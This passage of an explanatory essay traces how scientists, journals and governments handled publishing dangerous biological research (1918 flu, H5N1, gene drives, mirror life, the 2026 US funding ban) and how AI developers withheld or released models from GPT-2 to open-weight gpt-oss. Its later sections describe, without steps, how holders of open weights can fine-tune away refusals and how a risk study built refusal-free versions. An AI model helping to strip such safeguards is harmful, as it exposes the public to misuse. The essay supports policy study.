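| Bird flu that spreads through the air (2011–12) | The same board, the Dutch government and two journals | First the risk of misuse, then the value of the findings and the failure of redaction | Full publication after months of delay, then years of argument over funding |
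| Gene drives (2014) | The scientists who proposed them | The public should have a say before anyone built one | Shared safety rules, and no known release in the wild |
| Mirror life (2024) | 38 scientists | The danger was grave but at least ten years away | Some researchers gave up the goal, and the US government refused to fund it |

### Editors take responsibility

In February 2003, a group of journal editors and scientists, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, published a joint statement on security. They accepted that a paper's possible harm might sometimes outweigh its benefits, and that an editor should then ask for changes or reject it. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. These commitments can conflict, because an attacker would often need the same details as a scientist checking the result.

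Editors rarely had to decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish. The American Society for Microbiology already screened papers for its journals, and of the nearly 14,000 manuscripts it received in 2002, it sent two for extra review on security grounds.

In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone did them. It also proposed a national board of scientists and security experts. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise but couldn't block a paper.

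### The 1918 virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed around 50 million people, and the original strain later died out. Jeffery Taubenberger, a pathologist at a US military institute, spent about ten years recovering its genome from the preserved tissue of victims, one of whom had been buried in Alaskan permafrost. A team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recreated the virus. In October 2005, *Nature* published the last part of the genome and *Science* published tests of the live virus.

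Officials asked the new board for its opinion just before publication. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing and asked for a passage explaining why the work was useful and how the team had kept it safe. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that officials could advise him but couldn't prevent publication unless they classified the research.

Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy had disagreed about giving up nanotechnology research, but in the *New York Times* they both called publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus "extremely foolish". They argued that it was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because making the virus doesn't require plutonium.

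No misuse has come to light in the two decades since. Later tests in mice suggested that vaccines against the related swine flu of 2009 also protect against the 1918 strain, so defenders have a better remedy than Kurzweil and Joy expected. But nobody could count on that in 2005, and the board considered the matter only after the virus existed and the papers were almost in print.

### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By the end of 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed fewer than 600 cases in eight years, and more than half of the patients had died. The virus didn't spread easily between people, and flu researchers disagreed about whether it ever could.

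Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. Most such research is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

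Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and was soon quoted calling the virus "one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked the advisory board to read both.

The board's unanimous recommendation became public on 20 December. The board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals agreed to wait, provided that the government found a way to give the missing details to people who needed them.

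A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind to allow time for discussion, but the pause lasted a year. It applied to new experiments and did not settle what would happen to the two papers.

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu specialists. They concluded that the papers should eventually appear in full. The board met again at the end of March, read revised versions and questioned both researchers. This time it voted 18–0 to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's.

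Board members gave several reasons for changing their minds. The revised papers showed more clearly that the viruses were less deadly than the early reports had implied, and the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. New evidence suggested that the findings would help people who monitor flu in birds. The government had also just issued its first policy on reviewing dual-use research, so officials might find the next case sooner.

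Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted in the minority, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. Outsiders can't easily assess his complaint because the board met in private and some of the evidence was secret. But NIH had paid for the research and ran the board's office, so it had an interest in the outcome.

### Why the redacted paper didn't work

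The board changed its advice partly because the plan for a redacted paper had failed. Officials had spent three months trying to work out how to give selected readers the full text, and run into four problems.

Biologists and governments couldn't agree on who should have access to the full H5N1 results. Health officials and veterinary laboratories in countries with H5N1 had the strongest claim, along with vaccine makers and other flu researchers. These groups included hundreds of people in dozens of countries, and someone would have had to vet each of them.

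American law made it harder to share results with only some people than to publish them in full or keep them entirely secret. Export rules generally exempt publicly available research, but may require a licence to send unpublished details abroad. Anyone could also use the Freedom of Information Act to request papers the government held.

Few people believed that hundreds of readers would keep the details to themselves. Fouchier had already spoken in Malta about the work, and colleagues had seen the manuscripts.

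The last problem was diplomatic. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian virus, and keeping the results from Indonesian scientists would have looked bad. Indonesia had stopped sharing flu samples in 2007 because it feared that rich countries would turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. Countries had agreed only in May 2011 that those supplying viruses would share in the benefits.

These are strong reasons not to invent such a system in three months during a public dispute, but weaker reasons not to prepare one in advance.

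### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still couldn't send his revised paper to *Science*. The Dutch government argued that emailing it to Washington would export technology that could help someone make a biological weapon, and that European Union rules therefore required a licence. Fouchier first said he would send it without one, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June.

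Erasmus Medical Center, the employer of virologist Ron Fouchier, went to court to establish that he had never needed an export licence to publish his research on H5N1 bird flu. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that neither exemption applied, because the work had a practical aim and contained new methods. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

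The US board set up to judge dangerous research could only give advice, while a trade ministry with no special interest in scientific publishing could delay a paper by requiring a licence. Kawaoka, who worked in the United States, needed no licence for a very similar paper.

Scientists have since checked new strains of H5N1 for some of the changes the two teams found. People disagree about whether this has prevented any illness. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, challenges supporters of such research to name one drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that came from making a pathogen more dangerous. He also argues that Fouchier and Kawaoka could have made their point with a harmless flu virus. Using a harmless virus might have shown that flu viruses can change in this way, but it would have told people less about what to look for in H5N1.

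### Gene drives

Kevin Esvelt wants experts to review plans for mammalian viruses in confidence, but he favoured making plans for gene drives public. Gene drives spread genetic changes through wild populations. In July 2014 he and his colleagues described how the gene-editing tool CRISPR could make them practical in many species, and a companion article in *Science* discussed how governments might regulate them. Esvelt and his colleagues published before building a gene drive so that other people could object.

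Esvelt's two positions are consistent because publication gives defenders much more time to act against a gene drive than against a virus. A gene drive passes only from parents to offspring, so it needs many generations to spread and would hardly affect a slow-breeding species like humans, whereas a pandemic virus can circle the world in weeks. Scientists can also detect a gene drive by reading an animal's DNA, and can probably overwrite it with a second drive.

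In March 2015 two biologists in San Diego, who had thought of the idea independently, reported that they had made a CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies. If Esvelt's group had kept quiet, the idea would still have become public within a year. Because the discussion had already begun, the San Diego biologists joined Esvelt and others that summer in recommending safeguards for laboratories. In 2016 the US National Academies concluded that gene drives weren't ready for release.

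Early publication also spread Esvelt's suggestion that gene drives could be used to remove invasive animals. In 2017 he wrote that this suggestion had been a mistake, because a standard gene drive could spread to places where the species is native. Published descriptions of the method were also available to the student team that tried to build a gene drive for iGEM in 2016.

In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered a malaria project to stop its work there, shortly after the project released modified mosquitoes that didn't carry a gene drive. The project's supporters saw this as a setback for malaria control, but people have a real say over a technology only if they can refuse it.

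### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might not be able to attack it either.

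In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least another ten years. Some of them had hoped to make one but had given up the idea. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

A warning about mirror organisms could attract the attention of a hostile government, as warnings about biological weapons have done before. There were still good reasons to publish it. Nobody could use the warning to make such an organism soon. Mirror organisms had been discussed openly for decades, and scientists were already working towards them with public money, so silence would mainly have kept well-meaning people from learning about the danger.

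Wain-Hobson compares this with the roughly 15-year argument over bird flu. He thinks the critics of mirror life succeeded quickly because no powerful institution opposed them, whereas the heads of NIH had defended the flu experiments. Timing probably mattered too, because the flu researchers already had laboratories, grants and finished papers to lose, while most people had only a distant goal to give up by abandoning mirror bacteria. It is harder to agree where to stop when the work is closer to being useful. Chemists want to make mirror molecules as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers still disagree about which steps towards a whole cell are too risky.

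### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The US government responded to the bird flu dispute mostly by changing which research it would fund. In March 2012 it told agencies to look for dual-use projects involving 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In September 2014 it announced a second policy, which made universities responsible for reviewing such work too (Federal Register, 2014).

Several accidents embarrassed federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. A CDC laboratory may have exposed staff to live anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom, and CDC disclosed that in March another of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily. The pause affected about 20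 projects, and NIH later exempted around half of them.

Experts were supposed to use the time to weigh the risks against the benefits, but their estimates were very far apart. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who later criticised the horsepox paper, put the chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year of work on such flu viruses. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would do so less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of the first two figures is

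33,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3.3 million

times as high as his. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from infections in ordinary high-security laboratories, whereas Fouchier gave his own laboratory credit for extra precautions.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for projects likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. Few projects went through it. In 2018 the reviewers allowed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams to resume their flu work, but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it the following year.

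A broader policy came out in May 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic led many people to ask whether a laboratory had caused it. COGR, an association of American research universities, urged its members to prepare quickly because the policy would take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research broadly. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH responded in June by ending support for such research in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended the rest until a new policy was ready. Researchers had until the end of the month to report whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Senator Rand Paul supported the move and wanted an independent agency to review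 risky research. In July, *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of projects, some on tuberculosis.

Trump's order called for a new policy within 120 days. It took more than 14 months.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has the date 20 July, though officials released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. The ban applies to research on a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that aims for, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

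- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the protection that a vaccine gives
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- helping the agent to survive or spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent.

Wain-Hobson concludes that the ban covers the bird flu experiments and the re-creation of the 1918 virus. The ban probably doesn't cover a gene drive in mosquitoes, because the policy defines biological agents as microbes, infectious material and toxins.

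Research classed as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research can still get federal money. Suppose a team wants to test a new flu drug and knows that resistant viruses might appear. The lead scientist has to declare this in writing and assess the risks with a review committee at the university. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. A single national review board then judges whether the project stays within what is permitted. If the team later finds that it may have gone beyond that, it must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

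A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, false declarations could also lead to claims under the law against defrauding the government.

The policy also bans federal funding for any life-science research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or individuals of concern. Research in other countries needs a risk assessment if it could threaten public health or security.

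### Does it control publication?

The policy encourages journals to consider stricter review for manuscripts on potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but it gives nobody the power to forbid publication. If a journal asks, authors have to describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that came with their funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary from ASPR, describes the policy as no obstacle to publishing basic or applied research.

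Funding conditions can still affect what scientists publish. To keep its grant, a team must follow a plan that may require it to manage how it shares information and to warn a journal before submitting a paper. Universities must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. An information hazard can itself be one of the serious consequences that make research dangerous. A scientist who agreed not to publish a method to get a grant could lose the grant by publishing it.

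This is closer to what Inglesby and Esvelt wanted than to what happened with bird flu. Scientists have to think about publication before they do an experiment, while they can still change it. The disadvantage is that the public may never learn what the scientists agreed to omit, although the review board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

### Computers and mirror organisms

Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Scientists may use federal money to design new biological agents and to develop software that designs them. The rules apply once a proposal includes making or modifying the agent in a laboratory. The White House will set up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the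 same administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help people make harmful pathogens.

A ban on designing biological agents by computer would also have prohibited much ordinary vaccine and drug research. But the exemption for computer design covers the part of the work that is easiest to copy. Someone has to move a modified virus to share it, whereas anyone can download a published design, including people who have never applied for a federal grant.

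Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote, which counts creating them as a way of making an agent more harmful. The footnote covers finished organisms but does not specify how close a federally funded laboratory may come to making one.

### Supporters and critics

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced the policy as the first explicit ban of its kind. In a newspaper article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Bhattacharya compared the policy to Enrico Fermi's caution before the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Fermi calculated the chance of blowing up Chicago and went ahead only when he found it was zero. The comparison overstates how well biologists can calculate risk. Fermi had good measurements to work from, but when flu experts attempted a similar calculation, their estimates differed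 by a factor of millions.

The microbiologists' society, now called ASM, warned that shutting down research defined so broadly would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, who had defended parts of the horsepox work, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

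Wain-Hobson replies that the seven outcomes largely repeat the Fink committee's list of 2004, so nobody should find them shocking. But that committee listed experiments for scientists to discuss beforehand, and such a list may be too broad to use as a ban.

ASM also made the critics' best point, that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is unclear. The policy rules out a project with a "substantial risk" of a banned outcome and only requires review for one with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it puts no numbers on either phrase. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious university may drop projects that the government would have allowed. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research institute RAND, urges agencies to adopt objective criteria that human experts and AI systems could both apply.

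The agencies' guidance was supposed to settle some of this, but the policy gives two deadlines for it, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one section and 180 days (mid-January 2027) in another. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the suspended projects as paused until the agency set its requirements. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) published a survey of recent rules that described the policy but mentioned no agency guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review board are in place, so even projects that would pass the new review can't restart.

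### Preprints and private money

Journals and funders can control only the work that passes through them. Smith and Sandbrink made this point about journals in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022). A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before peer review, usually within days of finishing it. Some preprint servers check for dangerous content, but much less thoroughly than journals do, and authors can post the paper on another server or their own website. Thousands of people may have read the manuscript by the time an editor sees it. In 2011 the board had months to consider the bird flu papers because the authors waited for *Science* and *Nature* to publish them. The main preprint server for biology, bioRxiv, opened two years later.

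Smith and Sandbrink therefore wanted oversight to begin earlier. Open science encourages scientists, for other reasons, to register their plans in advance, and those plans could be checked for dual-use risks at the same time. Preprint servers could also agree on common screening, so that authors couldn't simply take a rejected paper elsewhere. That would help with careless authors, but not with those determined to publish.

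In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid of two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. An NIH official said that her agency had learned of the experiment from the news. The university replied that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that it hadn't needed to consult NIH because federal money hadn't paid for the experiment directly. NIH later accepted that the work hadn't required special review.

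The 2026 policy narrows this gap. A university that takes any federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research in all its laboratories and report it every year, whoever funds it. The government "strongly" encourages universities to stop privately funded projects of this kind, but only requires them to report the projects. It gives similar encouragement to companies that receive no federal money, but a company that never wants a federal grant or contract has little to lose by ignoring it.

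According to the policy, stopping such research everywhere in the United States would take a new law, and even that would not cover most work abroad. The horsepox team worked in Canada with funding from a private company, so the ban and the reporting rule probably would not have stopped them.

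## What have AI developers published and withheld?

Like the horsepox team, AI companies usually decide for themselves what to publish, because private money pays for most of their work and no official in the United States has to approve a release. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 was the first known case of a major laboratory keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

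### GPT-2

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages and could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a prompt of a sentence or two. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which acknowledged that the model needed a few tries to produce a good sample. GPT-2 did reasonably well about half the time on popular subjects and badly on obscure ones, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

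OpenAI published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said in a discussion covered by VentureBeat that they weren't highly confident people would use the model more for good than for harm.

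The company said it wasn't sure it had made the right decision and that other groups could reproduce the model. But it expected AI researchers to need rules about publication eventually, and wanted to start the discussion. In May it decided to release the model in stages, publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to look for misuse.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Other steps |
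|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some journalists tried the full model |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners received the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Partners continued their studies |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI also released a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The partners studied different risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the next largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could do the same.

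OpenAI found some people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The public also didn't have the full model during those nine months, so this finding was better evidence about the smaller versions than about the full model, which worried OpenAI most.

The detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI thought too low for the program to work alone. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website came from GPT-2. It would flag 95 of those and 495 posts by people, so only

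95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

of the flagged posts would be fake.

### The critics

Many AI researchers thought withholding the model was a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who suggested that it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS". She told The Verge, in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), that it put academics at a big disadvantage because few of them could afford to build such a model.

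People working on AI policy mostly liked the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They were glad somebody had started to develop norms for risky publications, even if this model wasn't especially risky.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's motives, but critics had a good case against how it handled the release. EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them. OpenAI had also let journalists try the full model before independent researchers could, which led to headlines about a robot apocalypse.

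EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision "responsible disclosure", another name for the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, because no vendor could fix the problem of convincing fake news and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the rest of GPT-2. The staged release resolved the complaint about the date, but there was still nobody to write a patch, and the detection program was a poor substitute for one.

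Withholding GPT-2 probably did little harm to research, because everyone had the full model after nine months. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that AI researchers had never published everything, and that few laboratories always released working systems. EFF worried more that the precedent would lead large private laboratories to see secrecy as acceptable, and this part of its warning has proved largely correct.

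Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, soon trained his own model of the same size as GPT-2 and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and others, he changed his mind. In *Addendum* he explained that even a model that wasn't very good at generating text might help somebody create a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message. His project showed that one determined person could match GPT-2's size within months, though not its quality. It also showed that people who disagree about a release can sometimes resolve the disagreement by talking. Szilard had failed to do this with Joliot, who had more to lose by waiting than Leahy did.

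### Safety or competition?

OpenAI was founded on the promise of spreading AI widely, but its founders soon privately agreed to become less open. They also had a financial reason to do so. By early 2017, they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than a charity was likely to raise, according to OpenAI (2024).

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, instead of releasing the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and got the model's reply. OpenAI (2020) explained that sales would pay for research, that small businesses couldn't afford to run such a large model themselves, and that the company could cut off anyone who misused it. At first it admitted only approved customers and reviewed the software they built with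 GPT-3 before it went live.

The third reason had some basis in fact. In a March 2024 comment to US officials, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-backed groups that were using its models to help with cyberattacks. It couldn't have done this if the groups had been running the models on their own machines. But the groups could have switched to another company's open model afterwards, so the benefit depended partly on how good the available open models were.

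OpenAI stopped publishing most of the science as well when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

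A month later he repeated the point in a talk at Stanford University. He thought openness was "a great thing" for less capable models and prevented power from concentrating among those who build AI, but that it would become irresponsible at some level of capability. His example in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including hiring the technicians.

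OpenAI's stated reasons thus moved from misuse in 2019 to a mixture in 2020 and mainly competition in 2023, while the models were getting more dangerous. The two motives are hard to separate because, by the racing argument, keeping secrets from rivals is also a safety measure. But in the GPT-4 report OpenAI also withheld information that outsiders needed. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people couldn't judge where GPT-4 was safe to use without knowing what data it was trained on. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and OpenAI gave some researchers access. They could test the model's behaviour, but they weren't told what was in the training data.

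In the same article, Jess Whittlestone said that individual companies shouldn't make these decisions and that independent third parties should have a larger role. A developer that showed its reasons to an outside reviewer would find it much harder to pass off a commercial secret as a safety precaution.

### What happens when a company releases weights

Other companies released the weights of their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), anyone with the weights can adapt a model more freely than a company selling access to a closed model would allow, and can run it on their own computers. A hospital, for example, could use an open model on patients' records without sending the records to another company.

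The developer loses control for the same reasons. It normally can't see what people do with their copies, and it can't take the copies back. In early 2023, Meta tried to restrict who could use its language model LLaMA, but the weights leaked within weeks. A staged release also works only if the weights stay secret until the developer publishes them. The company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion planned to let people use the model on the company's computers before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

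Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a person with the weights can train the model further and remove those refusals. Researchers are still trying to make safeguards that survive further training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a series of papers on how safeguards fail and how developers might prevent it. For now, anyone deciding whether to release weights should assume that some users will have the model without its safeguards.

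### Marginal risk

It doesn't follow that every release is dangerous, since criminals may already have something just as good. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra harm from an open model beyond what people could do with closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps. Fake product reviews, which OpenAI taught GPT-2 to write as a demonstration, show how the steps work:

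| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Dishonest sellers use the model to praise their own products |
| Find the risk without open models | They can already pay people, or use a closed model |
| Find the existing defences | Shops check who bought the product and delete suspicious reviews |
| Look for evidence of extra risk | Do more fake reviews get through after the release? |
| Ask how hard it is to defend against the extra risk | Can shops still rely on purchase records when writing costs almost nothing? |
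| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Nobody knows how many fake reviews go undetected |

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most past studies hadn't followed these steps. Researchers might show that a model gives dangerous information, for example, without checking whether a search engine gives it too. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. This doesn't show that the risk is small, and they called for more research.

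They also warned that the risks would change as models improved. They gave the use of AI to find software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, because defenders had coped with earlier automated tools. That risk changed quickly, and by 2026 AI could turn a patch into a working attack in under an hour.

The test has a weakness when developers apply it one release at a time. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, that serious danger starts at 60, and that everyone accepts a new model if it scores no more than 3 points above the last. Each release looks harmless. The seventh scores

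40 + 7 × 3 = 61,

and nobody has ever approved a jump from 40 to 61. Comparing each new model with the previous one needs a fixed limit alongside it.

US officials adopted a similar approach in July 2024. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring the risks and preparing to act. It chose monitoring and advised against restricting the models then available. It wanted the government to collect evidence and set thresholds for reconsidering restrictions. NTIA acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future models, so its conclusion isn't enough to decide what to do about models released two years later.

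OpenAI had told the agency that developers should have to test a model for catastrophic risks only if it cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build. This would spare small developers an expense they may not be able to afford. But if it becomes cheaper to build a model with a given ability, cost will become a worse guide to danger.

### OpenAI returns to open weights

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models put pressure on OpenAI to open some of its own, which it had closed two years earlier partly because of competition. Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source (Fortune, 2025). Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks thought an open model would help OpenAI reach customers who wouldn't use ChatGPT, such as financial firms that want to keep their data in-house.

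OpenAI released two models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train the larger model further until it reached "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

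The first question sets a fixed limit, which a test of marginal risk lacks. To answer it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They made versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They didn't release these versions.

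Even then, the retrained gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High". It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above a DeepSeek model that could search the web. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the retrained model hadn't reached "High", and the company released gpt-oss.

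This was a much better assessment than the list of worries that accompanied GPT-2. It examined what an attacker could turn the model into, whereas earlier developers had often reported only how reliably the released version refused harmful requests. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competing models in the same way.

But OpenAI wrote the test, ran most of it and judged the result. As a precaution, OpenAI had removed about half of some biology-related material from gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still performed about as well in biology as a similar model trained on all of it. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss because it considered the model safely below the "High" level in biology. It had just treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" and kept that model on its own computers.

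### The restricted models of 2026

Open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Both estimates come from tests, and a model that catches up on a test may still be less reliable in a real attack.

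Anthropic didn't offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model in April 2026. It gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. EFF's objection to the GPT-2 decision doesn't apply here, because vendors can fix software flaws.

OpenAI released some functions of a model and withheld others. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) identifies GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI had said it wouldn't deploy, or even train, a model with a "Critical" risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Releasing Astra therefore depends on safeguards that OpenAI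 controls, and users could remove those safeguards if OpenAI published the weights.

Meta was once the best-known American advocate of open weights, but it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. In August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

### What a few months buy

The lag between closed and open models matters only if defenders use it. Suppose that a vendor learns of a flaw from a restricted model on the day the model appears. If the vendor takes 30 days to write a patch and a typical customer takes 43 days to install it, the median for 2025, that customer is safe after

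30 + 43 = 73 days,

well before an open model catches up in four months. If the vendor takes 90 days, the total is 133 days, which is too late for a four-month lag but early enough for a seven-month one.

There may also be too many flaws to fix quickly. If a model finds 3,000 and the people responsible can fix ten a day, they will have fixed 1,200, or 40%, after four months. Defenders would then gain most by fixing the worst flaws first. Finding flaws faster would help little unless more people, or AI tools, also helped write and test patches.

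A few months help less in other fields. Changing how people respond to a familiar voice on the telephone takes longer than that, and so did testing and making the first COVID-19 vaccines. Still, a developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch how people try to misuse a new ability and warn others before open models have it. In 2024 OpenAI proposed something like this, with early access for companies that run essential services. It also proposed public work on screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks. OpenAI expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely eventually, so it saw restrictions as a way to gain time for this work.

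### The case for open weights now

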